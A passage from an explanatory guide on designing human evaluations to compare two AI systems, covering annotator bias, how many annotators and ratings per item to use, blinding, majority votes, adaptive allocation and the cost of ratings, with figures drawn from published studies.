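The value of s_R² in the worked example is invented, and real leanings can be larger. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models expressed a sentence's emotion in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model's emojis for 290 sentences on a five-point scale. Under the conventional analysis, which treats the three speakers as fixed, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the speakers as a sample of possible annotators, none of those 19 differences remained significant.

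A test with three annotators has very little power, so this doesn't show that the models are equally good. The unstable ranking is more worrying. Claude-3-Haiku came third with all three annotators, but first when one of them was left out and last when another was.

The study's variance figures imply an s_R² of about 0.14 for a typical pair of models, more than three times the value in the worked example. With one annotator, the standard error would then be at least 0.37 points however many sentences were used, which is larger than the 0.34-point gap between the best and worst of the eight models. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators at the present number of sentences. Even 27 may be too few, because the models' averages differed by no more than the annotators' conflicting preferences would produce by chance, so the data don't support a sound estimate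 of how large the real differences are.

Some of the leanings had an identifiable cause. One speaker gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another gave no measurable bonus for length. The models differed in how many emojis they usually produced, so the speakers' tastes affected which models they favoured.

False positives also occur in more ordinary tasks than emoji summaries. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, collected scores for the coherence and repetitiveness of automatic summaries. They fitted a statistical model to the scores and used it to simulate studies comparing equally good systems, each with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When the same three people made all the judgments, ordinary significance tests produced false positives in about 40% of trials instead of 5%. Having few annotators also sharply reduced statistical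 power, even when the analysis accounted for differences between annotators.

Readers often can't check for this problem. Steen and Markert also surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarisation systems published between 2017 and 2019, and 58 of them did not report the total number of annotators. If a paper reports only that 100 summaries received three ratings each, the ratings could have come from three people or from 300.

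Pandita and colleagues measured the effect on budgets by resampling real ratings. Their method extends the bootstrap, which imitates repeated studies by drawing data at random, with replacement, from one study. An ordinary bootstrap might redraw only the items. Their multi-level version redraws annotators too, in one of three ways that suit different datasets:

- If every annotator rated every item, it draws a set of items and a set of annotators. Each chosen annotator brings their own ratings of all the chosen items.
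- If annotators rated different numbers of items, it draws items, then draws annotators separately for each item from those who rated it. This loses track of any habit that an annotator carries from one item to the next.
- If groups of annotators rated batches of items, it draws batches, then items within each batch, then annotators from the group that rated the batch. An annotator's habits then affect the whole batch.

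The researchers tried the per-item and batch methods on social media comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. In each simulation, one model's ratings were a fresh draw from the human ones, and the other's were drawn the same way but with 30% randomly altered. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings at which the model with unaltered ratings was significantly better. With the per-item method, 500 ratings were enough on seven measures. With the batch method, four of these, including accuracy and recall, needed 2,500 ratings, and the other three needed 1,000.

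The fivefold increase is rough because Pandita and colleagues tested only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true ratio could be anywhere from about two to ten. The variance formula does predict a change in this direction. More ratings solved the problem in this simulation, but they also required more annotators. At one rating per comment, 2,500 ratings in batches of 20 take about 125 annotators.

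To choose R, the company needs an estimate of s_R² for its own task. Sadab and Sakhawat recommend a small pilot in which every annotator judges every item, but a small pilot may not be enough. If ten people each judged the same 20 prompts in the worked example, chance would contribute slightly more than real leanings to the spread of their averages, and the pilot would use 200 ratings, as many as the study itself. With that budget, the company would do better to use a value from an earlier study with similar annotators, or to check whether its choice of R changes much when s_R² is 0.02 or 0.10 instead of 0.04.

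### Dividing the work

The formula assumes that whoever scores A's response to a prompt also scores B's. If five people scored only A and five others scored only B, differences in their harshness would no longer cancel. If annotators' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, this alone would add 0.25/5 + 0.25/5 = 0.10 to V, about eight times the entire variance of the ten-annotator design. Half a point is a reasonable assumption, since the three Bangla speakers' average scores were 2.9, 3.3 and 4.4.

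The best evidence on how much the assignment matters comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, and a weighting scheme converted the errors into scores. Three translators rated every system's version of each document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by picking different subsets of the ratings.

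They judged each design by its stability, the probability that a repeat of the study would agree on the direction of every significant difference between systems. This is a strict standard, because one reversed pair counts as a failure. They compared three ways of assigning translations:

- No grouping: an annotator may receive more outputs from some systems than from others.
- Balanced by system: each annotator receives equal numbers of outputs from every system, but possibly from different documents. This removes the effect of general harshness.
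- Grouped by document: one annotator receives every system's output for a document. This also removes the effect of an annotator's strictness about a particular subject or style.

For English–German, grouping by document roughly doubled stability compared with no grouping. Balancing by system also improved stability a lot, though generally by less. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend grouping by document, and the company can do it for free. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well language models write, grouped responses this way by having each annotator who worked on an instruction score all nine models' responses to it.

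The results on equal workloads are harder to interpret. In the formula, if annotator j does a share w_j of the ratings, the middle term becomes s_R² times the sum of the squared shares, which is smallest when the shares are equal. If one of ten annotators does half the work and the others split the rest equally, the middle term is as large as it would be with 3.6 annotators doing equal shares, and the standard error in the worked example rises from 0.110 to 0.139. A platform that lets annotators take as many tasks as they like can easily produce such a split.

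Riley and colleagues found that equal workloads gave more stable results for English–German, but very unequal workloads did so for English–Chinese. Their explanation is that the English–Chinese translators agreed less about individual documents but more about the overall ranking of systems. An annotator who rated a large share of the documents would therefore reach about the same ranking as anyone else, whereas small shares made each annotator's results noisier.

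The simulation may also have contributed. In the most unequal English–Chinese studies, one person, chosen from three candidates, rated each half of the documents. There were only nine possible pairs of people, so some repeats would have used exactly the same ratings and had to agree. Riley and colleagues recommend equal workloads anyway, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce noise. This is probably right for the company, which can't know in advance whether any one annotator would give the same overall answer as the others.

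The company could apply both recommendations simply by randomly splitting its 200 prompts into ten blocks of 20 and giving each annotator one block, with both systems' responses to every prompt. Steen and Markert used blocks of five documents and let nobody rate more than one block. Deliberately sending coding prompts to programmers is also acceptable. According to Judd and colleagues, matching people to items non-randomly does not bias the comparison if everyone judges both conditions, though it usually makes the comparison less precise.

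Teams sometimes try to remove differences between annotators by standardising their scores afterwards. The usual method, z-scoring, subtracts each annotator's average from their scores and divides the result by their standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly. It helped most when they had not grouped translations by document or when workloads were very unequal. With grouping and equal workloads, the gain was modest for English–Chinese and quite small for larger English–German studies.

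Standardising subtracts one number from all of an annotator's scores and divides the results by another. When an annotator scores both responses to every prompt, the subtraction does not change the difference between the two scores, so only the division has any effect. It gives more weight to annotators who use a narrow range of scores and less to those who use the full scale. Neither step removes an annotator's bias towards one system. With only one annotator, standardising cannot change which system scores higher or whether the difference is significant, because it shifts and rescales all the scores together.

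Standardising can even do harm in an unbalanced study. If one annotator happened to score mostly B's responses and B is better, that annotator's average is high partly because B is better, and subtracting it removes some of B's real advantage. Language testers often use a many-facet Rasch model instead, which estimates raters' severity separately from ability and task difficulty (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026). Such a model would account for the annotator having seen more of B's responses, but grouping the responses is easier and avoids the problem.

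### The case for a sole expert

Many practitioners nevertheless advise using one person. hamel.dev's *Q* (2025), from an FAQ on evaluating language models, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a single expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. One person can decide what counts as a good answer without a committee or conflicting ratings to reconcile. hamel.dev's *Q* on outsourcing adds that an internal expert knows things about users that are hard to write into a rubric, and that outside annotators without this knowledge may introduce new disagreements.

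These are good reasons when a team is still working out what it wants from its system. A single expert can read 50 responses in an afternoon, notice that the chatbot keeps recommending a discontinued product, and change the rubric the same day. The company doesn't need an estimate for the wider population to know this is a fault. A pool of annotators would first have to calibrate by comparing their ratings and agreeing on a standard, which takes time and money.

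An expert's consistency matters less when the aim is to compare two systems for a wider population. Experts who apply the rubric more evenly have a smaller s_E², but their leaning remains. If the product specialist were perfectly consistent, s_E² would fall from 1.0 to zero, but the standard error would fall only from 0.220 to 0.208.

Skill is a stronger argument, because a large pool doesn't correct a mistake that everyone in it makes. Suppose ten crowdworkers can't check facts, so as a group they underrate B by 0.3 points. Their standard error is 0.110, but their typical error, including the bias, is the square root of 0.110² + 0.3², or about 0.32. If experts judge the facts correctly on average, and their individual leanings are as large as in the worked example, a single expert has a typical error of 0.22. In this case the company should prefer the expert, or several experts if it can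 find them.

With two experts, the company could have them discuss every pair and agree on a rating. *EditScore* (2025), which concerns the quality of edited images, found that pairs of experts who discussed their rankings reached identical results more often than experts working alone. A single pair's rankings matched the whole group's majority vote more than 97% of the time on average. If discussion works like averaging two opinions, the standard error in the worked example would be 0.160. Splitting the prompts between the two experts would give 0.168 in half the working hours. Discussion is therefore more useful when individual ratings matter, or when one expert is likely to spot an error the other missed.

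hamel.dev does allow for several annotators at larger organisations, such as a multinational whose users come from different cultures, while maintaining that one is often enough. But whether one is enough depends less on the size of the company than on how much its users differ and whether they would accept the expert's judgment. A small company with a general-purpose writing assistant may have customers with very different tastes, and a large one that checks tax calculations may need only a competent accountant.

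### Blinding, order and authors as annotators

The formula also assumes that leanings average out to zero over the population the company wants to describe. This assumption may fail if the annotators built one of the systems. If ten developers each favour their own system by 0.3 points, the average of their ratings is still wrong by 0.3, and adding ten more developers doesn't reduce that error.

Researchers often do their own annotation because they are available and know the material. For *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle long texts, all the human annotators were authors, and each spent about 90 hours on quality checks. This doesn't show that they were biased, and checking a benchmark's items leaves less room for favouritism than choosing between one's own system and a rival's. A team whose members rate their own system should say so and, if possible, have outsiders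 rate a sample too.

The simplest protection is blinding, which means hiding anything that could tell annotators which answer the team hopes for. They should not see the systems' names, and the company should remove giveaways such as a characteristic greeting or a different font. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how much a prompt's wording affects evaluation results, went further. It recruited three students with no previous connection to the study and told them that their work would appear in a paper, but not what the paper was about.

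A developer may recognise a system's style even when its name is hidden. The company can test for this by asking annotators, after they finish rating, to guess which response in each pair came from B. If an annotator guesses right on 80% of pairs, the blinding has failed for that person. The annotator may still have rated fairly, but the company can no longer rely on blinding to ensure it.

The order of responses and prompts needs similar care. Suppose an annotator picks the left-hand response on the 10% of pairs that seem too close to call. If the systems are equally good and B is always on the left, B wins all of these pairs and half of the other 90%, for a win rate of 55%. Randomly choosing the side for each pair brings the expected rate back to 50%. The company should also shuffle the prompts, as Steen and Markert did with the summaries in each block, so that no type of prompt always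 comes when the annotator is tired. This is most important with a single annotator, who judges all 200 pairs.

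## Choosing how many ratings each response gets

The company has split its 200 pairs among ten annotators, so one person judges each pair. A cautious colleague proposes that two people judge every pair. If the company can afford only 200 ratings, it would have to drop 100 of its prompts to do this.

### A second opinion or another prompt

Call the total number of ratings T. The number of prompts, N, is then T/K, and the variance formula for the study's average becomes

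V = K × s_I²/T + s_R²/R + s_E²/T

where s_I², s_R² and s_E² are the variances of the prompt effects, the annotators' leanings and the remainder. K now appears only in the first term, which grows with it. A second rating of an old pair helps to average out misreadings and slips, but so does a first rating of a new pair, and the new pair also makes the result depend less on which prompts the company happened to draw. The ten annotators' leanings matter equally in both cases. One rating per pair is therefore always at least as precise as two, and the choice makes no difference only if B has the same advantage on every prompt.

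With the same invented variances as before (0.64, 0.04 and 1.0), 200 ratings from ten annotators give these results:

| Ratings per pair | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.202 |

To match the 200 single ratings, a study with two ratings per pair would need 139 prompts and 278 ratings.

Leanings aside, K ratings of the same pair are worth

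K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

ratings of different pairs, where ρ = s_I²/(s_I² + s_E²) is the reliability of one rating. Here ρ is 0.39, so two ratings of a pair are worth 1.44 ratings of different pairs, and ten are worth 2.2. However many people judge the same pair, their ratings are never worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

A company that only wants an average should respond to noisy ratings by adding prompts rather than collecting more ratings of each response. A second rating of the same response is worth more when agreement is low, rising from 0.11 of a rating of a new response when ρ is 0.80 to 0.72 when ρ is 0.16, the figure for creativity in the Persian texts. But it is never worth more than a rating of a new response.

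A cheaper option for a team that can't get more prompts is to have the second annotator judge fresh responses to the same prompts. This averages out some of the randomness in the models' output, which a second rating of the same responses does not reduce. If that randomness accounts for 0.24 of the 0.64 in s_I², then 100 prompts with two different pairs of responses per prompt, each rated once, give a standard error of 0.119. Rating the same 100 pairs twice gives 0.124.

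### Majority votes

Many teams collect three ratings for each pair of responses and keep the majority's choice. Suppose two annotators agree on 72% of pairs, which implies that each picks the worse response about 17% of the time. With 300 ratings, a team can have one person judge each of 300 pairs or three people judge each of 100.

The 300 single preferences are worth about 132 error-free judgments. A majority of three is wrong only 8% of the time, but 100 such majorities are worth only about 72 error-free judgments. Majorities of five on 60 pairs are worth 52. If B is really better on 59% of pairs, the single ratings estimate that figure to within about 8.5 points, just enough to exclude 50%. The majorities of three have a margin of 11.5 points and leave the question open. (Both margins ignore annotators' leanings.)

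The loss comes from having fewer prompts, not from the majority rule, since averaging the three votes instead would give about 70. A majority of three multiplies B's measured lead over 50% by 2 − a, where a is the rate at which two annotators agree. At 72% agreement the factor is 1.28, and it can't exceed 1.5, because annotators who do better than guessing agree more than half the time. But cutting the number of prompts to a third multiplies the margin of error by √3, or about 1.73.

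Dorner and Hardt make the same comparison for classifiers. They prove that with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. They suspect the same is true of any budget, and a search of more than four billion combinations of settings supported this.

Uneven difficulty strengthens the case for single ratings. When half the pairs have an error rate of 2% and half 40%, as in the earlier example, a majority of three votes still has a 35% error rate on the hard half. The 300 single ratings are then worth 101 error-free judgments, while the 100 majority votes are worth only 42.

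When annotators' mistakes favour one system, extra votes per response can correct the ranking, which extra prompts cannot do. In the earlier example, where annotators recognise B's better responses 70% of the time and A's 90%, single ratings give B an expected win rate of 45%. Majorities of three raise it to 47%, majorities of five to just under 50%, and majorities of seven to 51.7%, which puts B, the better system, ahead.

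Dorner and Hardt allow for exceptions of this kind, but seven votes per pair would be a poor remedy. The company would need about 3,400 pairs, or about 24,000 ratings, for the margin of error to exclude 50%. The calculation also assumes that annotators overlook B's strengths independently. If none of the seven can check a fact, they may all make the same mistake. Hiring someone who can check it would be cheaper and more likely to work.

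### Evidence from translation

Riley and colleagues also simulated studies with single and double rating, using their translation data, which has nearly 140,000 ratings of segments that are usually one sentence long. They again judged each design by its stability, which they call stable ranking probability. This is the probability that a repeat of a study matches the direction of every significant difference between systems, whether or not those differences are significant again.

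The researchers compared simulated studies of n documents, with one rating of each translation, against simulated studies of n/2 documents, with two ratings of each translation by different people. They had only three ratings of each translation to draw from, so two simulated studies of the same documents would by chance share about a third of their ratings under single rating and two-thirds under double rating. This overlap would have made double rating look more stable than it is, so they drew new documents for every simulated study.

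Rating each item once produced consistently more stable rankings in both language pairs, and Riley and colleagues recommend it when the budget is fixed. Their translators were experts who did this work regularly, and the researchers warn that the balance may differ for less experienced raters or other tasks. A stable ranking can also be wrong, since a biased method can produce the same error every time. But the result matches the variance formula, and it comes from people scoring systems' outputs, as the company's annotators do.

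The English–Chinese translators agreed much more on the overall ranking of the systems than on rankings for individual documents, which shows how much averaging over documents helps. Riley and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two translators' rankings had an average tau of 0.29 on single documents and 0.85 over all the documents that both had rated.

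*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many single ratings are needed to rank translation systems. Professional translators marked errors in ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs. For each language pair, two or three sets were human translations and the rest came from 2020 machine translation systems. The researchers then simulated studies with one rating per sentence and three consecutive sentences from each document. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that gave an average Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the ranking from the full data. With ten sets, a tau of 0.9 means that about two of the 45 pairs of sets are in the wrong order.

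The English–German comparison required 951 ratings per system, and the Chinese–English comparison required 3,720. These figures are specific to those systems and that scoring method, so they aren't a standard for chatbots. The fourfold difference between two similar tasks is more useful. The Chinese–English systems were presumably harder to separate because their scores were closer together relative to the noise.

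Freitag and colleagues found that, with 900 ratings per system, rating only three consecutive sentences from each document ranked systems more accurately than rating longer stretches of fewer documents. Sentences from the same document tend to share its difficulties, so a fourth sentence adds less information than the first sentence of a new document. This effect is related to the choice between single and double rating, which the study didn't compare.

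### The case for more than ten ratings

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google, appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They argue that adding ratings per item is often more effective than adding items, and that reliable comparisons usually need more than ten ratings per item.

They base this on a simulator. For each item, such as a social media comment, it sets a split of opinion, perhaps 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", and draws K human responses from that split. It also draws K responses for each of two models. Model A's responses come from the same split as the human ones, and model B's come from that split with random noise added, so A is better by design. The researchers repeated this for N items and checked whether a significance test detected that A was better. They tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings,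 with up to 500 per item.

They fitted the splits to five sets of real labels. One covers the toxicity of social media comments, DICES covers the safety of chatbot conversations, and D3code contains judgments of offensiveness by people in 21 countries. The last two contain answers to questions about tweets on work, one with five possible answers and one with twelve.

The best K depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy compares a model's most common response to an item with people's most common response. Total variation compares the whole split of responses. If people label an item "toxic" 70% of the time and the model does so 60% of the time, they differ by 10 points on "toxic" and 10 on "not toxic", for a total of 0.2. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result when 30% of B's split was noise, and the K that worked best at that budget.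 The last column divides the budget by K.

| Labels | Accuracy: ratings needed | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: ratings needed | Total variation: best K | Items this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Work tweets, 5 answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Work tweets, 12 answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

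Pandita and colleagues also tried two other measures. One counts the items on which each model comes closer to people's split, and its best K ranged from 1 to 80. The other, a distance between splits called KL divergence, did best with 100 or more responses on four of the five sets. Across all four measures, the best K was above ten in 13 of 20 cases and 1 or 2 in the other seven.

When the metric is accuracy, a small K works better because majority votes over many responses hide the noise that makes B worse than A. When a model gives 100 responses to an item, a little noise rarely changes the most common one, so B looks almost as good as A. In one set of simulations based on the toxicity labels, each with 2,500 ratings, A scored higher than B on accuracy 86% of the time with one response per item, 70% with five and 41% with 100. Ties probably explain some of this fall, since they are common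 when 100 responses per item leave only 25 items.

Total variation gave more surprising results in the same simulations. It put A ahead 86% of the time with one response per item, 78% with five and 82% with 100. It did better than single responses only with 250 responses on each of ten items, and then only slightly, at 87%. The paper's confidence intervals also give less support to large K than its significance tests do. For total variation, the intervals were narrowest with one to eight responses per item. A narrow interval isn't enough to detect a difference if the measured difference also shrinks, but these results weaken the case for "more than ten" as a general rule.

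Homan, Korn and colleagues ran similar simulations for numerical scores in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026). They fitted their simulator to seven datasets, including product reviews and several collections of offensive or abusive messages. Model A's scores came from the same distribution as people's, and model B's average on each item was too high or too low by a random amount. For moderate differences between the models, with budgets from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings, 100 ratings per item worked best on six of the seven datasets. Five or ten worked best on the seventh, a hate speech dataset.

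Their main measure, mean absolute error, is the average absolute difference between a model's mean score for an item and people's mean score. Noise increases this error for both models and shrinks the difference between them. Suppose B's mean is 0.1 too high on every item while A's is exactly right, and individual responses from people and models alike have a standard deviation of 0.2. With one response per item from each source, B's error exceeds A's by only 0.014. With 100 responses, the gap is 0.077, which is more than five times as large and much closer to the true 0.1. Adding items instead would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but the expected gap would still be 0.014.

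Homan and colleagues expected that a measure that only counts which model is closer on each item would benefit more from additional items. Their results on real datasets only partly support this. With moderate differences, this measure also did best with 100 responses per item on six of the seven datasets. With larger differences, the best number fell to between 1 and 50.

For accuracy, *Forest vs Tree* found one or two ratings per item best on four of its five sets of labels. Google's own summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, goes further than these results. In it, Korn and Welty (2026) write that using one, three or five raters per item is "often insufficient" and that practitioners often need more than ten. But they also write that more items generally help more than more raters when the goal is to match a majority vote. They compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000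 people can each try one meal or 20 people can each try the same 50. They recommend the first approach for an overall sense of quality, which is what the company wants.

### Why the answers differ

In the translation studies, people score what the systems produce. If one annotator is too generous to B on one prompt and another is too harsh on the next, the errors tend to cancel in the average. In the simulations, the models give the same kind of responses as people do, and people's responses are the reference they must match. The company has no such reference. Its systems write answers to customers, and its annotators say which answer is better.

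Homan and colleagues recognise this difference. For systems with complex outputs, they suggest dropping the reference, simulating only the ratings each system receives, and choosing a different measure. They report no results for this version of the method, so their figure of 100 doesn't apply to the company's study.

A study can use people's labels as a reference without collecting many ratings per item. Dorner and Hardt compare classifiers by how often they agree with the majority label, and one label per item is best for that comparison. Total variation instead measures how closely a model reproduces a split of opinion. One response can't show how people are split on an item, so measuring the split accurately takes many.

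The simulations also leave out the main reason for adding prompts, which is that the gap between two systems varies from prompt to prompt. B is a degraded copy of A, so it is never truly better on any item. Real systems have different strengths, and even a clearly better one may lose on 40% of prompts. This variation (s_I²) makes repeated ratings wasteful. Without it, a simulated study can succeed with six items, or even one. A company that compared two real chatbots on a single prompt would learn only which one was better on that prompt, even with 240 annotators.

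Increasing K in the simulator also adds responses from each model. At K = 100, the test has 100 responses to every item from each model and 100 from people. But a team that pays 100 people to rate one chatbot response still has only one response from the chatbot.

Some of the apparent benefit of more ratings per item may come from having more annotators. Pandita and colleagues' later study, which resampled real ratings, included a design in which the same K people rate all N conversations, so K is also the total number of annotators and K = 1 means one person rates everything. For mean absolute error on DICES, the best K was 100 under this design, but 40 when the simulation drew raters separately for each conversation.

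The batch design in that study is closer to the company's choice. Each annotator rates 20 comments, so the number of annotators depends on the total budget, not on K. One rating per comment was best on four of the eight measures, including accuracy. The other four, which all compare distributions of labels in some way, did best with between 4 and 40 ratings per comment.

Even when accuracy is the measure, single ratings are not always best. In the later study, accuracy gave the best results with 40 ratings per item on DICES and 100 on D3code, whereas in the earlier simulator it had done so with one and two. The later study changed both how responses were generated and how model B was degraded, and either change could be responsible. A team building a set of reference labels therefore shouldn't copy a number from either study. It can instead run the simulator, which Google has released, with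 its own measure and a realistic guess at how much people disagree.

### When to collect more than one rating

The fixed-budget argument applies to averages over prompts. If the company needs to score individual responses, for example to decide which ones to show as models of good service, it needs several ratings of each. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number required. To reach a reliability of r when one rating has a reliability of ρ₁, a team needs

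k = r × (1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁ × (1 − r))

ratings per response. For a reliability of 0.80, this means about 10 ratings when ρ₁ is 0.30, as it was for satisfaction with the film recommendations, and 21 when it is 0.16. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study of crowdworkers' scores for individual translations that arrived at a similar figure of at least 15. Few companies can afford this for every response, so it makes sense to score a small selection carefully and use single ratings for the rest.

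Measuring how much people differ also requires repeated ratings, but the number depends on the question. To estimate within 10 percentage points the share of people who find a particular joke offensive, the company needs up to 96 people to judge that joke. To estimate how often two people disagree about its jokes in general, it needs only two ratings of each. The disagreement rate across 100 jokes is an unbiased estimate of the average, although it gives almost no information about any one joke. The advice to collect more than ten ratings suits the first question much better than the second.

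Even research on predicting a panel's opinions offers some support for spreading ratings out. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined three collections of conversations that several people had labelled for emotion. The second additional label on an item improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. When the goal was to cover many items, spreading a fixed budget evenly beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, significantly so at 14. The paper limits this finding to these collections and this procedure, which seems right.

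A team may also run out of prompts. Suppose the company has only 60 real questions about refunds but can pay for 300 ratings from its ten annotators. With the variances used earlier, going from one rating per pair to five lowers the standard error from 0.177 to 0.134. With five ratings, the 60 prompts contribute more than half of the variance, so further ratings would help little. If the company cares only about these 60 questions, the prompt term drops out, and going from one rating to five lowers the standard error from 0.144 to 0.086.

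### Deciding where ratings go as they come in

So far, the company has fixed K before anyone starts rating. It could instead use the first ratings to decide which responses get the rest.

Getting a second rating only for flagged responses works well when checking for rare behaviour. Of the 1,000 responses in the safety officer's study, the annotator flagged 67 as harmful, but only 18 of those were. A second annotator who is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently could judge just those 67, and would flag about 16 of the harmful responses and only two or three of the harmless ones. The share of flagged responses that are truly harmful would rise from 27% to 87%, with 67 extra ratings instead of 1,000. However, the second annotator would never see the two harmful responses that the first one missed, and may well misjudge the same confusing responses as the first.

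The same approach would bias a comparison between systems. Suppose the engineer asks a second annotator to check only the 88 pairs that B lost, and replaces the first verdict with the second. Chance disagreements could then only favour B. At 72% agreement, about 28 of the 88 would switch to B, raising its win rate from 56% to 70% without any change in the systems. If the company wants to recheck pairs, it should choose them without regard to which system won.

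Researchers have made more progress on adaptive methods for choosing which systems to rate. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) observe that a competition with 15 systems spends much of its budget on systems that clearly won't win. Their methods first collect ratings of every system on a few items, then rank the systems after each new rating and use the ranking to choose which system to rate next.

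The simplest of the successful methods chooses each system with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With 15 systems, the leader receives about 30% of the later ratings, the runner-up 15% and the last system 2%, whereas an equal division would give each about 7%. A more elaborate method estimates which system's next rating would add most to confidence in the ranking, so it gives fewer ratings to a leader that is already far ahead. It can also handle a system that is added late.

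Zouhar and colleagues simulated these methods on 37 translation evaluations from 2023 to 2025, with 290,000 ratings in total. They measured success with a version of Kendall's tau that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Averaged over different budgets, equal division scored 0.924 and the rank-based method scored 0.951, which closes about a third of the gap to a perfect score. The more elaborate method did no better, at 0.950.

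The gain disappears if a team starts with easy items and uses simple averages. In simulations of this, the rank-based method scored 0.849 and equal division 0.873, because the leading systems had moved on to harder items while the others had faced only easy ones. Zouhar and colleagues corrected this with a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty and fills in the missing scores, which raised the rank-based method to 0.903. A random order of items avoids the problem without a model. Starting with hard items did less harm. Even with simple averages, the rank-based method stayed slightly ahead, at 0.939 against 0.928.

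Annotators may become stricter without noticing as an evaluation goes on, because they see more and more output from the best systems. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which a simulation on existing ratings can't reveal. Uneven allocation also makes it harder to have one person judge every system's response to a prompt, so an annotator's general harshness may no longer cancel out when systems are compared. The organisers of the same translation competition nevertheless used dynamic allocation in the live human evaluation for its 2026 edition.

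These methods are of little use to the company while it compares only A and B, because each annotator reads both responses to a prompt and both systems receive the same number of ratings. They would be useful if the company had a dozen candidate versions of B and wanted to find the best one.

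## Pricing the design

So far the company has compared designs by counting ratings, as if it paid for nothing else. It also has to obtain prompts and to find and train annotators. If c_N is the cost of one prompt, c_K the cost of one rating and c_R the cost of taking on one annotator, then

total cost = N × c_N + N × K × c_K + R × c_R

The cost of a prompt includes everything the company does only once for it, such as choosing it from the logs, removing the customer's name and running both systems. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for models that give legal advice in Chinese, gives enough detail to calculate a cost per question. Students earning $7 an hour wrote 800 clients' questions at $0.70 each. Two legal experts earning $15 an hour then reviewed them all, which added $0.56 per question, for a total of $1.26.

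*Business Domain Expert* is a job listing from Mercor, which recruits professionals to evaluate AI models. Each expert spends three to ten hours solving a task, then about two hours ranking and scoring five models' attempts at it. At the advertised $60 to $80 an hour, the preparation costs $180 to $800 and the rating $120 to $160. The preparation should be counted as a cost of the rating rather than of the prompt, because a second expert would also have to solve the task. A second opinion is therefore very expensive in this design, whereas the same expert could judge a sixth attempt in perhaps 25 minutes.

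### What a rating costs

Researchers can recruit annotators through Prolific, a website for paid studies. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, they must pay at least $8 an hour and should pay at least $12. Prolific adds a fee of about 43% for companies, which raises $12 to $17.14, and 33% for universities. For people with verified expertise, such as lawyers and programmers, Prolific's *Domain Experts* recommends $30 to $100 an hour. Mercor's website gives an average of $86 an hour, as Fortune (2026) reported. Rates in older papers often come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026).

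The price of a rating depends on how long it takes as well as the rater's rate of pay, and it varies about a thousandfold among recent studies. At the cheap end, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, used crowdworkers to label TikTok comments. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used physicians to rate answers to patients' questions, and *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used lawyers to judge legal documents written by a language model. At the expensive end, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, used professionals to compare whole pieces of work.

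| Study | One rating | Pay | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | A label for a comment | $12 an hour | $0.08 |
| *RAVEL* | A score for a piece of writing | $10 for nine | $1.11 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Three scores for a medical answer | $25 an hour | $1.66 |
| Yang and colleagues | A choice between two legal documents | $125 or $1,000 an hour | $4 or $32 |
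| Patwardhan and colleagues | A comparison of professional work | Median US wage for the occupation | $86 |

Many of the lawyers volunteered, so their rates are estimates of what their time was worth. The company's examples use a made-up price of $2 per rating, which would buy about seven minutes of a participant's time on Prolific at the recommended minimum rate.

The form of the question also affects the price. Yang and colleagues had lawyers either choose between two documents or score each one against a checklist written by experts. Choosing took a median of 1.92 minutes and scoring took 4.73. The researchers had told a model to write the documents at three levels of quality, so they knew which one was supposed to be better. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order 67% of the time and their scores matched it 54%, with ties counting as half.

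Based on these figures, the company is right to ask for preferences, but the better documents were usually longer, and the lawyers may have chosen them for their length. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, they estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. A checklist also records which requirement a document failed, which would be more useful to the company's engineer than a preference alone.

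### A comparison that takes over an hour

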